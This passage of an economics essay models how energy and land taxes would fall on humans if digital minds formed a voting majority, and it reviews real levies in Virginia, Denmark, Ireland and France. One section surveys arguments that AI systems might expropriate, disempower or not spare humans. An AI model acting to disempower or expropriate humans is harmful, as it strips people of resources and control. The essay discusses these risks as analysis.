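These times depend heavily on the rate of return. At 5.8% instead of 4%, the fortune would last even under the fifty-cent tax. Investments might well earn more than that if digital minds were expanding the economy quickly.

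The tax is also a poor way to take money from the very rich. At fifty cents, a human with $50 million who uses ten times the average amount of energy would lose about $109,000 a year, or 5.5% of the $2 million that the fortune earns. A footprint tax would ruin humans with modest savings long before it took much from the richest, so if a few people own most human wealth, humans would keep most of it.

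### Why a land tax hits the present owner

An energy tax takes money gradually, but a permanent land tax can take much of an owner's wealth on the day the government announces it, because buyers subtract all the future tax from what they will pay. Economists call this capitalisation.

The farm hectare in the earlier comparison of land taxes earns $300 a year in rent. An investor who wants a 4% return will pay $300 ÷ 0.04, or $7,500, for it. If the government announces a permanent tax of half the rent, the hectare will earn $150 a year after tax, and the investor will pay only $3,750. The new owner pays the tax each year but still earns 4% on the purchase price. Whoever owned the land at the announcement bears the whole loss and can't avoid it by selling, because the price has already dropped.

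Landowners can lose wealth before any law passes, because land prices will fall as soon as buyers expect a future digital majority to tax land heavily.

Phasing in the tax would only somewhat reduce owners' immediate loss. If the rate rose by a tenth of the full amount each year for ten years, and buyers anticipated the increases, the hectare's price would drop at once by about $3,160 instead of $3,750. Neidle (2026), in *What would a land value tax actually do?*, recommends a slow phase-in for England because he fears a sudden collapse of prices in places such as Kensington, though he warns that it may not be enough to prevent one.

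A Danish reform made it possible to test whether home buyers take future land taxes into account. In 2007, Denmark merged 270 municipalities into 98, and each new municipality had to set a single land tax rate. Rates therefore rose in some places and fell in others. *Land Taxes and Housing Prices* (Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou, 2017) reports that between 2003 and 2007 the average price of a single-family home rose by 481,000 kroner where the tax went up and by 557,000 where it went down. After adjusting for other differences, the study concluded that prices had changed by the full present value of the change in future taxes.

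Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, studied the same reform and found no effect on home prices. They followed repeat sales until 2019 and compared neighbouring areas that had merged. Their estimates rule out full capitalisation unless buyers discount future costs by at least 8% a year, far above the usual estimates for housing. They reproduced a price effect like the earlier one, but it disappeared once they excluded holiday homes and controlled for the number in each area.

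Nielsson and colleagues suggest that landlords passed the tax on to tenants, which Danish rent controls allow. This doesn't easily explain why they also found no effect for single-family homes, most of which are occupied by their owners. Evidence from Sweden is mixed too. *House Price Responses to a National Property Tax* covers more than 100,000 sales around a large tax cut and finds that prices rose only for properties with very high tax values. That tax also fell on buildings, so the study is a less direct test.

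The later Danish study seems more convincing because it covers a longer period and makes closer comparisons. Full capitalisation is therefore a reasonable prediction if investors calculate carefully, but it is not certain. Without full capitalisation, present owners lose less, while tenants and later buyers share the cost. That would be worse for humans who rent, but would also shift some of the burden to digital minds that buy land later.

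A land tax can cause hardship even if the owner never sells. Neidle discusses people who own valuable property but have little cash, and notes that many English farmers report earning only about 1% a year on the value of their land. Many humans could be in this position if digital minds need sites for solar panels. If a solar company would pay $30,000 a year for a hectare, as in the earlier example, a human taxed at half the rental value would owe $9,000 a year on 0.6 hectares that produce their food but no cash. They would have to lease out the land, sell it or borrow.

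Neidle's model lets owners postpone part of the tax, with interest, until they sell or die, though he says few people have used similar schemes abroad. *Equity and Efficiency Effects of Land Value Taxation* (Schwerhoff, Edenhofer and Fleurbaey, 2022) finds that a government concerned only with efficiency should tax land value fully, but that a lower tax may be better if it also cares about how the burden is distributed.

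### Changing the assumptions

If digital minds each used 1,000 watts instead of ten, humans would pay only 2.4% of the energy tax. The average human would still lose $651 a year under an equal dividend, because they would use far more energy than the average mind. The transfer from humans to digital minds would stop only if digital minds used as much energy each as humans, and would reverse if they used more. A trillion minds at 1,000 watts each would use about fifty times as much energy as the world does now. Unless most of that energy came from sunlight, the waste heat alone would warm the planet by roughly 0.6 degrees, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula.

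If humans own the data centres, their losses could be larger or smaller. For example, if they rent out hardware at a fixed price that includes electricity, they also pay the digital minds' tax until those contracts end. This raises the average human's loss by $438 to $1,519, while each digital mind keeps its whole $15.19 dividend. Humans would lose the same amount if they owned all the land and the government raised the same revenue by taxing its rent.

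When contracts come up for renewal, the money might flow back to the humans who own data centres. If hardware is scarce, digital minds will compete for it, and the dividend lets each of them offer $10.81 a year more. The owners could then collect an extra $10.8 trillion in rent, as much as humans lost through the tax. Humans would break even on average, but those with no stake in a data centre would still lose $1,081 each, and the owners would gain at their expense. If companies can easily build more hardware, competition will keep rents close to cost, and the money will stay with digital minds or pay for more of them.

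Humans can reduce their losses by using less energy. If they all halved their use, the average net payment would fall from $1,081 to $538, but they would also give up heating, travel and other things they valued. Each kilowatt-hour they gave up would be worth at most five cents more to them than its pre-tax price, or they would keep using it. If this excess value were spread evenly between zero and five cents, the lost benefits would average $274, for an average total loss of $812.

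Cutting back matters more at high rates. At fifty cents, if each human got by on 500 watts, the $500,000 would last about 130 years rather than 30. But 500 watts is a fifth of what they used before, and might not be enough to keep a body healthy in a cold climate.

### What carbon-tax studies find

No government has taxed a population like the one in the illustration, but economists have often estimated how carbon and fuel taxes affect rich and poor households. They call a tax regressive if it takes a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich, and progressive if it does the opposite. *Distributional Impacts of Carbon Pricing* (Ohlendorf, Jakob and colleagues, 2020) covers 183 results from 53 studies in 39 countries. Of these, 118 were regressive, 52 progressive and 13 proportional. The results leave out what governments do with the revenue and don't show how large the effects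 are.

Studies were more likely to find the taxes progressive in poorer countries, where the poor often can't afford cars or much electricity. Digital minds would also use little energy, but their incomes might be even lower relative to the energy they use.

Many of the disagreements come from differences in method. *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation* (Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon, 2026) compared 217 estimates from 71 countries. For France alone, it lists four studies that found a carbon tax regressive and one that found it progressive. Studies were less likely to find a regressive effect if they modelled a tax on the emissions from making imported goods, or if they let households change what they buy. Ohlendorf and colleagues found a similar pattern for household responses, but it weakened in some of their checks. Economists also disagree about whether rich or poor households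 cut back more. The poor have stronger reasons to save money, but more of their energy goes to basic needs.

The most useful comparison for the illustration comes from *Vertical and Horizontal Redistributions from a Carbon Tax and Rebate*, in which Cronin, Fullerton and Sexton (2019) used records for 322,000 American families to calculate the effects of a carbon tax that raises $100 billion a year. The tax took 1.21% of yearly income from the poorest tenth and 0.52% from the richest tenth. They thought spending was a better guide to how well off people are over a lifetime, and they also accounted for the automatic rise of American benefits and tax thresholds with prices. On that basis the tax was progressive, costing the poorest tenth 0.45% of their spending and the richest tenth 0.80%. A human who lives on savings wouldn't get the automatic increase in benefits.

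After paying for those adjustments, the government had enough revenue left to give each person $229. Almost every family in the poorest tenth then gained, by $294 on average, while the richest tenth lost an average of $1,270. This matches the net-gain rule, because the rich use far more carbon than the average person and the poor use less.

Digital minds would undo that protection by lowering average use, because dividends protect poor humans only while the average is higher than their own use. If the United States had a hundred digital minds for every human, and they shared the money equally with humans, each person's $229 would shrink to two or three dollars. The poorest tenth's average gain of $294 would become a loss of nearly $50.

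Averages also hide large differences between families with similar budgets, partly because some need more heating, cooling or petrol than others. Cronin and colleagues tested a plan that used the revenue to raise existing benefits by 5.9%. The poorest tenth gained $109 on average, but 47% of those families lost money, since many received small benefits or none. When the revenue went to lower payroll taxes and higher pensions instead, the poorest tenth gained $18 on average, but 68% of them lost money. Even with no rebate, the tax redistributed more among families with similar budgets than between richer and poorer groups in the lower half of the population.

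Cronin and colleagues assumed that families didn't change their energy use, and they ignored effects on wages and investment returns. Their results therefore can't show what would happen at very high rates, but differences in need would matter more as rates rose. Suppose two humans each have $500,000 invested and $18,000 a year of other spending. One lives somewhere mild and uses 1,500 watts, and the other lives somewhere cold and uses 4,000. With a tax of five cents per kilowatt-hour and an equal dividend for every mind, they lose $642 and $1,738 a year, and both can live on their investments indefinitely. At fifty cents, if neither cuts back, the first runs out of money after 44 years and the second after 21.

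## Would a digital majority set the rates too high?

Voters might choose an energy tax that humans could pay from their savings indefinitely, or one high enough to exhaust those savings within decades. Economists have a standard model of how people vote on a tax when they share the revenue. A modified version predicts the energy tax that a digital majority would want.

### How a voter chooses a tax rate

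Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, imagine a government that takes the same share of everyone's income and pays the revenue back in equal sums. As with the energy dividend, anyone with a below-average income gains. Even a majority of such voters would stop short of making all incomes equal, because a higher tax makes people work less, which leaves less to share. Under majority rule, the outcome is the rate that the voter with the median income prefers, since poorer voters want a higher rate and richer ones a lower rate. Meltzer and Richard use this to explain why taxes rose in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, as governments gave the vote to poorer people.

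Energy use can take the place of income in this reasoning. Meltzer and Richard didn't consider energy taxes or pollution, so what follows is an adaptation of their model and not a result of theirs. Suppose that every mind receives an equal dividend and suffers an equal share of the harm from energy use. If the tax rises by one cent, a voter pays one more cent on each kilowatt-hour they use. Their dividend grows by one cent for each kilowatt-hour that the average mind uses, minus the revenue lost because everyone cuts back. The cutbacks also reduce the harm that the voter suffers. The voter wants the tax to keep rising until these gains and losses balance:

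ē − e = (t − d) × f

Here e is the voter's own energy use, ē is average use, t is the tax rate, d is the external cost of one more unit of energy, and f is how much average use falls for each unit of tax. The left side is what the voter gains from other minds when the tax goes up. The right side is the revenue lost through lower use, minus the value of the harm avoided. Solving for the tax rate gives:

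t = d + (ē − e) / f

This is Meltzer and Richard's condition if we leave out the harm and replace energy with income. A voter who uses the average amount of energy wants the corrective tax. Anyone who uses less wants a higher rate, and the gap between that rate and the corrective one is larger if people find it hard to cut back.

### What a digital voter would want

In the previous section's example, each of a trillion digital minds uses 10 watts and each of ten billion humans uses 2,500, for an average of about 34.7. The deciding voter is therefore a digital mind. Suppose they use these amounts when electricity is untaxed and costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If each kilowatt-hour also does four cents of harm, its full social cost is fourteen cents.

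Suppose also that a 1% rise in price makes every mind use 1% less energy, which economists call a price elasticity of one. The fall in average use per unit of tax is then ē/p, where p is the price including tax. Substituting this into the formula gives a simple result:

p = full social cost × ē / e

The digital voter wants a price of 48.5 cents, about 3.5 times the full social cost. The tax is 38.5 cents, of which only 4 cents correct any harm.

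Compared with the corrective tax, this rate makes each digital mind about $10.70 a year better off and each human about $2,700 a year worse off, counting both the money and the change in harm. In total, digital minds gain $10.7 trillion a year and humans lose $27 trillion, a net loss of more than $16 trillion. A digital majority that cared about humans at least half as much as about itself would reject the higher rate.

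Digital voters would want the highest taxes when they only just outnumbered humans, because each of them would then receive a larger share of what humans pay.

| Digital minds per human | Preferred price, as a multiple of full social cost | Preferred price per kWh | Human energy use at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 126 | $17.60 | 14 W |
| 10 | 24 | $3.31 | 76 W |
| 100 | 3.5 | $0.49 | 515 W |
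| 1,000 | 1.2 | $0.17 | 1,430 W |

Humans could not cut back as far as the first two rows require, because a body needs about 100 watts from food. They would keep paying the tax until they ran out of money. Humans would therefore be in most danger around the time they lost their majority, and in less danger once copying had made each share of the dividend small.

The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. Suppose there are a hundred digital minds per human. If a 1% price rise cut everyone's use by 2%, digital voters would want a price only 1.6 times the full social cost. If it cut use by 0.8%, they would want a price nine times the full cost. If it cut use by less than about 0.7%, they would gain from every further increase in the tax, however high it already was. Humans close to subsistence use would probably cut their use by even less than 0.7%.

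A far-sighted majority might still choose a lower rate. Meltzer and Richard's model has no savings, and the adaptation likewise covers only one year at a time. If a very high tax would exhaust human savings in a decade, digital voters might collect more in total from a lower rate that humans could keep paying.

### What would change the result

The next table uses the example's prices and populations, and all minds still share the harm equally. It changes who votes, who receives the revenue or how much energy digital minds use.

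| Who votes | Who receives the revenue | Energy use per digital mind | Preferred tax per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Everyone | 10 W | 38.5 cents |
| Everyone | Everyone | 1,000 W | 4.2 cents |
| Everyone | Humans only | 10 W | 3.9 cents |
| Humans only | Humans only | 10 W | 4.1 cents |
| Humans only | Everyone | 10 W | A subsidy of 9.8 cents |

If digital minds use 1,000 watts each, the deciding voter uses close to the average amount of energy and has little to gain from overtaxing humans. If digital minds used more than humans, a digital majority would want a tax below the corrective rate.

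Two other rows come close to the four cents of harm only by coincidence. If the harm were two cents, digital voters who received no dividend would oppose any tax, while human voters who kept the revenue would still want about four cents. Humans suffer only 1% of the harm, so they would want the tax mostly for the money it takes from digital minds.

The subsidy in the last row shows how badly a human majority could treat digital minds. Human voters would want energy to be almost free, and to fund this they would charge every mind, human or digital, about $1,500 a year. A ten-watt digital mind costs only about $18 a year to run, so it could never pay that charge. Denying votes to copies would protect humans from a digital majority, but it would leave the copies unprotected from a human one.

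If a few digital minds run very fast, they raise average energy use without changing the median voter's use. The majority would then want an even higher tax. The fast minds would lose from it, as humans would, so they would have a reason to help humans oppose it.

### How well the model fits human voters

Meltzer and Richard's model, which predicts that governments redistribute more where incomes are more unequal, has a mixed record. Gouveia and Masia (1998), in *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?*, found little sign of this in American states between 1979 and 1991. Luo (2021), in *Inequality and the size of US state government*, also reports that state-level data contradict it. But when *On the size of US government* added saving and repeated elections to the model, the predicted total of American transfers was quite close to the actual total.

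Hanson's *Em Redistribution* suggests that wars may affect tax rates more than votes do. He observes that big increases in top income tax rates over the past two centuries mostly followed wars in which more than 2% of the population served. The top American rate rose from 15% to 67% in 1917. After he allows for wars, increases in top rates don't correlate with democracy. He also notes that governments redistribute mainly within a nation and very little between nations, so humans might be safer in a country of their own.

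*Regulation Versus Taxation* (Alesina and Passarelli, 2010) contains the closest existing model of voting on pollution. In that model, a majority sets a pollution tax too high if an increase costs the median voter less than it costs the average person. This is more likely when a small minority causes most of the pollution. The distortion is smaller when the government pays the revenue out to everyone than when it spends the money on a public good.

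They also find that a majority may prefer a limit on pollution to a tax, even when the tax would be better for society, because a limit doesn't affect anyone already below it. An energy limit of 400 watts per mind would not affect the digital minds in the example, but humans would have to live on a sixth of what they use. Unlike a tax, a limit would raise no money, so digital voters would choose it only if they cared more about reducing the harm than about the dividend.

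Young-Brun (2023), in *Public acceptability of carbon taxation*, modelled how households in twenty European countries would vote on a carbon tax. In all twenty, the voted rate was below the best rate for society. Paying the revenue back to households raised the voted rate by only a few percent. In theory, a majority could choose a rate above the best one, for instance if the median voter lived in a city and needed little energy.

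European households differ much less in their energy needs than humans and ten-watt digital minds would, so they have less to gain from taxing one another. Still, even digital minds might resist a high tax. In Young-Brun's model, voters want a lower tax if necessary energy takes up more of their budget, and the digital minds in the invented city spend a quarter of their $40 income on energy before tax. They would support a high tax only if they trusted the government to pay the dividend.

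### Would digital minds leave humans alone?

Hanson thinks digital minds might respect human property for reasons that don't depend on kindness. In *The Age of Em*, he compares humans with today's retirees, whom workers don't kill for their savings. According to a passage that Econlib (2016) quotes, emulations may be reluctant to expropriate humans if both groups rely on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems, and if many emulations still have personal ties to humans. An emulation that helped seize human shares and bonds would weaken the laws that protect its own. It would also have less to gain over time, as humans' share of the world's wealth shrank.

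Hanson makes a similar argument in *Prefer law to values*, where he suggests thinking about future robots as people think about a country to retire in. Retirees don't need the locals to share their values, only to obey the law and respect property. If robots used the same law with humans as among themselves, he thinks humans could live comfortably on their "retirement income" for a long time.

This argument applies better to theft than to taxation. Seizing humans' shares would alarm every digital mind that owned shares. An energy tax passed by an ordinary vote would leave courts, contracts and banks working as before, and would cost digital shareholders very little. Hanson mentions this kind of danger himself, writing that people in a democracy facing large-scale immigration might worry that the newcomers could vote to overturn the law under which existing residents prosper.

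How much the gain would matter to digital minds also depends on how poor they are. The extra $10.70 a year in the example is tiny compared with a human fortune, but it is about 60% of the annual cost of running a ten-watt mind.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, points out that the law protects the weak only while a majority, weighted by power, remains committed to it. Human majorities could already take a minority's property, but they seldom do. This restraint should survive the arrival of digital minds if it comes from how institutions work, but it might not if it comes from empathy or conformism. Emulations would probably inherit those traits from the people they copy, but other AI systems might lack them.

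Salib and Goldstein (2026) also see shared law as a source of safety. Using game theory, they argue that today's law is likely to leave humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other even though the conflict badly harms both. They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue. Corporations have these rights but can't vote in ordinary elections, so a legal system could grant them to AI systems without creating a digital majority.

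The speed of emulations makes Hanson's hope more fragile. In the Econlib exchange, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that emulations experience millennia in one human year. He calculates that even a 0.5% chance of each generation expropriating humans would amount to a chance of around 40% per human year, which corresponds to about a hundred generations. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope", and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the age of em might last.

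Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. Laws and habits that discouraged one generation from taking human property would probably discourage the next, which would lower the total risk. But faster voters would have more chances to change a tax. If emulations running a thousand times faster than humans held an election every four years of their own time, they would vote every 35 hours of human time.

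Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that a superintelligence would not leave humans alone just because they need so little. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction of the light. Yudkowsky compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, since being able to afford it easily doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay.

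Yudkowsky doesn't think trade would save humans either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this doesn't guarantee that a human's work is worth more to a superintelligence than the land or sunlight that keeps the human alive. He grants that a superintelligence that wanted to could power every human body with about 800 gigawatts, or 100 watts for each of eight billion people.

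His essay refutes the claim that a small human share is safe merely because it is small, but it does not address Hanson's other reason, that taking the share might damage institutions that digital minds depend on. The essay also concerns superintelligences that don't care about humans at all. A copy of someone's brain would probably still care about that person's children, so the essay is a better guide to AI systems built from scratch than to brain copies.

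Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, question whether institutions would keep serving humans. They argue that economies and governments have looked after people fairly well partly because they needed human work. About 60% of American output goes to labour, and workers can strike. A government that fails to meet basic needs eventually collapses. If AI did the work, these pressures would weaken even if nobody changed the constitution. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

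Like Korinek and Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outbid humans for land and energy if they use them more efficiently. In their milder scenario, humans remain rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. In the more extreme one, humans struggle to meet their needs even though the world is wealthy.

A footprint tax would give the state a new reason to keep humans alive, since humans pay 71% of the energy tax in the previous section's example. But this protection would be weak. Workers can withhold their labour every year, whereas people who pay the tax from savings can run out of money, and the state would then lose no revenue by neglecting them.

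Humans might notice the danger and act before they lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, which it says all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose power. American politics in 2026 gives some reason to doubt that voters would be so passive.

### When humans vote and computing pays

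American states have long taxed data centres more lightly than many other businesses. According to Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026), around 38 to 40 states offer them tax breaks, including exemptions from sales tax on servers, cooling equipment or electricity. Georgia's exemptions cost an estimated $2.5 billion in state and local revenue in 2026.

Virginia has gone furthest in charging for energy. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. Taylor's *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (2026) calls it the first statewide American tax specifically on data centres' electricity. For a digital mind that needed a petaflop of computing power, the tax would add about $120 a year to the operator's bill.

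The tax was a compromise that let data centres keep a larger benefit. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* explains that legislators had considered repealing the sales tax exemption, which saved the industry $1.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Virginia will refund anything the new tax collects above $600 million a year, which data centres would reach by using about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Even at that limit, the exemption would be worth three times what they paid in the new tax.

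Haner points out in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal* that Virginia's rate doesn't depend on the source of the electricity. It therefore matches climate damage as poorly as the invented city's tax does.

Elsewhere, legislators have mostly tried to reduce the exemptions. *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions* (Collins, 2026) reports that the changes could raise the cost of new projects by 7% or more. Arizona's budget froze its exemption through 2029 after a public backlash (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). North Carolina's governor wanted to end all such incentives, but a budget deal in July only trimmed them (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax breaks*).

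Washington's governor has proposed ending the state's last exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year. Robinson reports that the governor's plan would also make developers pay for the power they use, bar data centres from raising other customers' electricity costs and impose strict water standards. The legislature has not yet approved the plan.

Popular support hasn't always been enough to end a tax break. In June 2026, Pennsylvania's House voted with bipartisan support to revoke the state's tax exemption for data centers, the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026) reported. Both chambers passed repeal language that month, but it never reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026). Wisconsin adopted its exemption through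 a 2023 budget amendment, although an identical bill had never received a Senate hearing or vote. By October 2026, both major-party candidates for governor wanted to end it, Focal News' *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026) reports.

A simple voting model would have predicted heavy taxes on data centres years ago, since they use a lot of energy and cannot vote. One likely reason they avoided them is that concentrated industries can lobby effectively, a possibility that Alesina and Passarelli acknowledge but leave out of their model. Rich humans might also lobby to protect themselves from a digital majority, at least while they still had money to spend on politics.

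Data centre operators could also threaten to move elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that this threat had protected the industry's tax breaks in Virginia, but weakened as other states considered their own restrictions or moratoriums. Humans would find it harder to make this threat, because they can't take their land with them and they need food and warmth wherever they live. Moving would help them only if another government charged less.

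## What happened when real levies fell on bodies and basic needs?

Governments have struggled to tax food, water and fuel even at modest rates. Since 2014, Ireland, France, New Zealand and Canada have dropped such charges or plans for them. A Dutch charge on household sewage and a Swiss charge on heating fuel have lasted, and Denmark plans to tax emissions from its farm animals. All these governments answered to human voters far more than a government with a mostly digital electorate would.

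### Estimating what a body emits

Denmark's tax on livestock emissions would be the first of its kind. Under the June 2024 plan, set out in Økonomiministeriet's *Klimaløsning for landbruget mv* (2024), the tax starts in 2030 at 300 kroner (about €40) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and rises to 750 kroner by 2035. An average deduction of 60% cuts the effective rates to 120 and 300 kroner.

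The expert group report *Grøn skattereform* (Svarer, Cordtz and colleagues, 2024) proposed calculating livestock emissions from the averages in Denmark's national greenhouse gas inventory, rather than measuring the gas from each cow. The averages vary with the kind of animal, its housing and how the farmer handles its manure. Farmers already report most of this information. A farm's calculated emissions would fall if it adopted an approved way of cutting them, such as a feed additive.

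An average Danish cow emits about six tonnes a year, according to The Scottish Farmer's *Denmark introduces world's first cow tax*. At 300 kroner a tonne, the tax is 1,800 kroner, which the deduction reduces by 1,080 to 720. If the deduction is a fixed sum per animal, as in the expert group's design, a farmer who gets the cow down to five tonnes still deducts 1,080 kroner and pays 420. Cutting a tonne therefore saves the full 300 kroner, and the farmer would owe nothing for a cow that emitted 3.6 tonnes.

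But a farmer who buys another average cow gets another deduction, so the tax on the extra animal is only 120 kroner per tonne. A tax-free allowance for every digital mind would have the same weakness. Owners would still have a reason to run each mind efficiently, but much less reason to avoid making another.

The tax will hardly change what humans pay for food. A Danish dairy cow gives roughly 10,000 litres of milk a year, so an annual tax of 720 kroner per cow adds about one euro cent to the cost of a litre.

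The low rate reflects a fear that production would move abroad and continue emitting there. Svarer and colleagues proposed three options, with effective rates on livestock of 750, 375 and 125 kroner a tonne. The lowest matches the rate for Danish mineral-processing firms that might otherwise lose business to foreign competitors, and the 2024 plan starts slightly lower. A government that applied this reasoning to digital minds would tax them lightly, since they could move abroad too.

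Denmark's new coalition kept the tax in its June 2026 programme, according to Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026). Important details were still undecided in late November, including how the deduction will work and what the rate will be after 2035. B.T.'s *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports that Denmark's Climate Council wants politicians to review the tax in 2027 instead of 2032. The council expects the wider farm agreement to fall up to 1.4 million tonnes short of its 2030 target of 2.2 million tonnes of cuts. The farmers' organisation Landbrug & Fødevarer, which helped negotiate the agreement, opposes any large change before the tax begins. For at least the first two years, the proceeds will go into a fund for the livestock industry's green transition, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

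New Zealand, where farming causes about half of emissions, had planned to start charging farmers earlier, in 2025, under Jacinda Ardern's Labour government. The Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Pricing agricultural emissions* (2022) describes a levy on businesses that had at least 50 dairy cattle or 550 "stock units" (a weighted count of sheep, cattle and deer), or used more than 40 tonnes of nitrogen fertiliser a year. It would have covered about 23,000 farmers and growers and 96% of the sector's emissions. Pigs, poultry, goats and horses would have been exempt because they emit so little.

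Exempting small emitters saves paperwork, and in New Zealand it would have cost little revenue. The same rule could strongly favor a digital majority. A city that taxed only minds using more than 100 watts would exempt every digital mind that runs on ten watts but tax almost every human, because a human needs about 100 watts in food alone.

The levy met strong opposition even though the government planned a low price and would have used the revenue to help farms cut emissions. *Groundswell unsurprised by weak support for Govt policy* (Marshall, 2022) describes about 500 protesters bringing tractors and pickup trucks to an Auckland park. In a poll for the lobby group Federated Farmers, 57% of respondents opposed pricing farm emissions before other countries did, and 26% were in favour. Mentioning other countries in the question may have made opposition look stronger.

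A new government shelved the levy in June 2024, according to DairyReporter's *New Zealand abandons plans to price farm emissions* (2024). At first it still intended to price farm emissions by 2030. In October 2025 it ruled out a methane tax, saying it could close farms and send jobs and production overseas, according to 1News' *Govt to lower methane reduction target, rules out methane taxes* (2025).

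Dropping the price on farm emissions may harm the environment. The Ministry for the Environment's *New Zealand's second emissions reduction plan 2026–30* (2026) projects that the country will exceed its emissions limit for 2031–35 by 8.7 million tonnes. The government had earlier expected farm pricing to cut emissions by 10.6 million tonnes in those years, though it hadn't set a price and some of the cuts might have happened anyway. The country's Climate Change Commission concludes in *Agriculture Emissions reduction monitoring report summary* that dropping pricing and weakening the 2050 methane target have limited the incentives to cut emissions. The policy could change again. The governing coalition lost its majority in the 2026 election and needs the Opportunity Party's support to stay in power, according to The Irish Times' *Ruling coalition fails to win majority in New Zealand election*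 (2026).

The Netherlands has for decades charged households for the waste that they send down the drain. Its water authorities count this waste in pollution units, which Waterschapsblad (2025), the authorities' official gazette, defines by how much oxygen the waste uses up in a year. The starting point in Dutch law is to calculate the units by measuring and sampling the waste water, as Staatsblad (2026), the national gazette, explains. For homes, the authorities simply look at who lives there. A person living alone counts as one unit and any larger household as three, however much water they use, according to the water authority HDSR's *Hoeveel belasting ga ik betalen in 2026?*

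*Calculation examples for rates in 2026*, from the water authority Noorderzijlvest, lists a price of €106.27 per unit. A household of two or more pays for three units, or €318.81, 19% more than in 2025. That is €159 each for a couple and €53 each for a family of six. Flushing less doesn't lower the bill, but poor households can apply to have the tax waived.

The Dutch charge is the closest of these cases to a tax on having a body, and it shows how crude such a tax can be. If the law counted digital minds as residents, a couple with a million of them on a server at home would pay no more than they do now. That would be fair for sewage, which digital minds don't produce, but the same formula would make no sense for electricity, which they do use.

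Estimated charges like these also require lawmakers to specify whose emissions are covered. A Danish official needs to know whether an animal is a cow or a pig, and lawmakers taxing estimated human emissions would have to state that the tax applied to humans. This would make its effect harder to disguise than that of a tax on metered energy.

### Water in Ireland and fuel in France

Ireland had long paid for household water out of general taxation. After the financial crisis, the government set up a national company, Irish Water, and planned to charge €4.88 per 1,000 litres for supply and sewage combined. Each household would get 30,000 litres a year free, plus 21,000 for each child. Based on the regulator's estimates of normal use, a person living alone would have paid about €176 a year and a couple €278.

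Protests in the autumn of 2014 drew well over 100,000 people in one day. The government then capped the bills at €160 for a single adult and €260 for larger households, and offered every registered household a €100 grant, which reduced the cost to €60 or €160. Even so, fewer than half of customers paid the first bill on time. The government suspended the charges after the 2016 election, and a 2017 law abolished them and refunded those who had paid. Irish law now allows a charge only for household use far above the average, with more leeway for large families and people with medical needs.

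One dispute was over how to prove who lived in a home. Irish Water asked customers for the personal number the state uses for tax and welfare, to check their claims for free allowances. People objected to giving it to a water company, and the government dropped the demand. A free allowance per person requires counting people, which is much harder when new digital ones can appear in seconds.

France's fuel tax included a carbon charge, which began at €7 a tonne in 2014 and had reached €44.60 by 2018. It was due to rise to €55 in January 2019. That rise and a plan to tax diesel more like petrol would together have added about 6.5 cents to a litre of diesel and 3 cents to a litre of petrol. Someone who drove 20,000 kilometres a year in a diesel car using six litres per 100 kilometres would have paid an extra €78.

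On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts across France to protest a planned rise in the carbon tax on fuel. Many came from small towns and the countryside, where people can't easily manage without a car. World oil prices had already pushed up the cost of fuel, and most of the tax revenue went into the general budget instead of back to households. The government cancelled the rise in early December, and the tax stayed at €44.60 per tonne of CO2 in the years that followed.

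The yellow vests soon made wider demands about wages, taxes on the rich and the political system, so the €78 charge can't have been the only cause of the revolt. But the French and Irish cases suggest that people may reject taxes far smaller than they could afford. The equal-dividend tax in the earlier illustration, with a trillion digital minds, would cost the average human $1,081 a year, many times more than either charge.

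### What people believed they would lose

In early 2019, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed about 3,000 French adults about the obvious remedy for the French tax, which was to give the money back. Their survey, published in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), described a carbon tax of €50 a tonne on top of existing taxes. It would add 11 cents to a litre of petrol and 13 cents to a litre of diesel, and every adult would get €110 a year from the revenue. About 70% of respondents rejected the plan, and about 10% accepted it.

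Douenne and Fabre then compared what respondents expected to gain or lose with each household's estimated gain or loss, based on national spending data and respondents' own answers about heating and driving. Adjusted for household size, the average respondent's estimated gain was about €24 a year, but the average expectation was a loss of about €89. Around 70% of households would have gained, but only 14% of respondents thought theirs would.

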